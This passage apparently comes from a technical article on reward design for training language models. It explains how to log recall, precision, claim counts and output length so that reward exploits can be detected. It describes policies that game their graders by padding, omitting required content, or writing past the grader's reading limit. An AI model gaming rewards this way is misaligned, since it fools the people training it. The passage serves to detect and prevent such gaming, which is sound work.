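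Rewards need a separate rule for outputs that give the grader nothing to check. Under $F_\beta$, an empty note scores zero because its recall is zero, whereas the all-or-nothing factuality reward gave it full marks. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which compares captions with a reference, gives a neutral reward when the judge finds no differences. Full marks in that case would have favoured short or vague captions.

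### What to log during training

A single reward curve can rise while either exploit develops. Developers can separate them by logging recall, useful precision, the number of claims and the length of outputs, and comparing each with the untrained model's figures on the same prompts. These patterns follow from the definitions, though nobody appears to have tested them as a diagnostic tool:

| Recall | Useful precision | Claims | Length | Likely explanation |
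|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | Rise | Rises | Padding with unneeded claims |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Rises | Wordier phrasing |
| Falls | Steady or rises | Fall | Falls | Omission of required content |
| Falls | Falls | Steady or rise | Steady or rises | Filler in place of required content |
| Steady | Rises | Fall | Falls | Good editing |

Real runs can mix these patterns. With the standard coverage reward in the FORK study, recall rose by 13 percentage points, precision fell by 21, and length nearly quadrupled, because the policy added both required content and padding. With FORK at $\beta = 1$, recall and precision both rose above the untrained model's.

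Length should be logged separately because the reward may not reflect it. In the video search system that *CoRe* describes, the grader read each rewritten query only up to a fixed length. Text past that limit did not affect the score, so the score would give no sign if the policy became more verbose.

Critical facts such as allergies should have their own recall figure, apart from the average. Counting refusals and empty answers separately would show whether recall fell because many notes got slightly shorter or because a few were missing.

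The recall and precision figures should come from a stronger grader than the one used in training, and preferably from a list that the reward does not use. If both used the same list, a gap in it would not show up in the logs. Checks also need to start early. In a repeat of the medical experiment, the weighted-sum policy's appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps.
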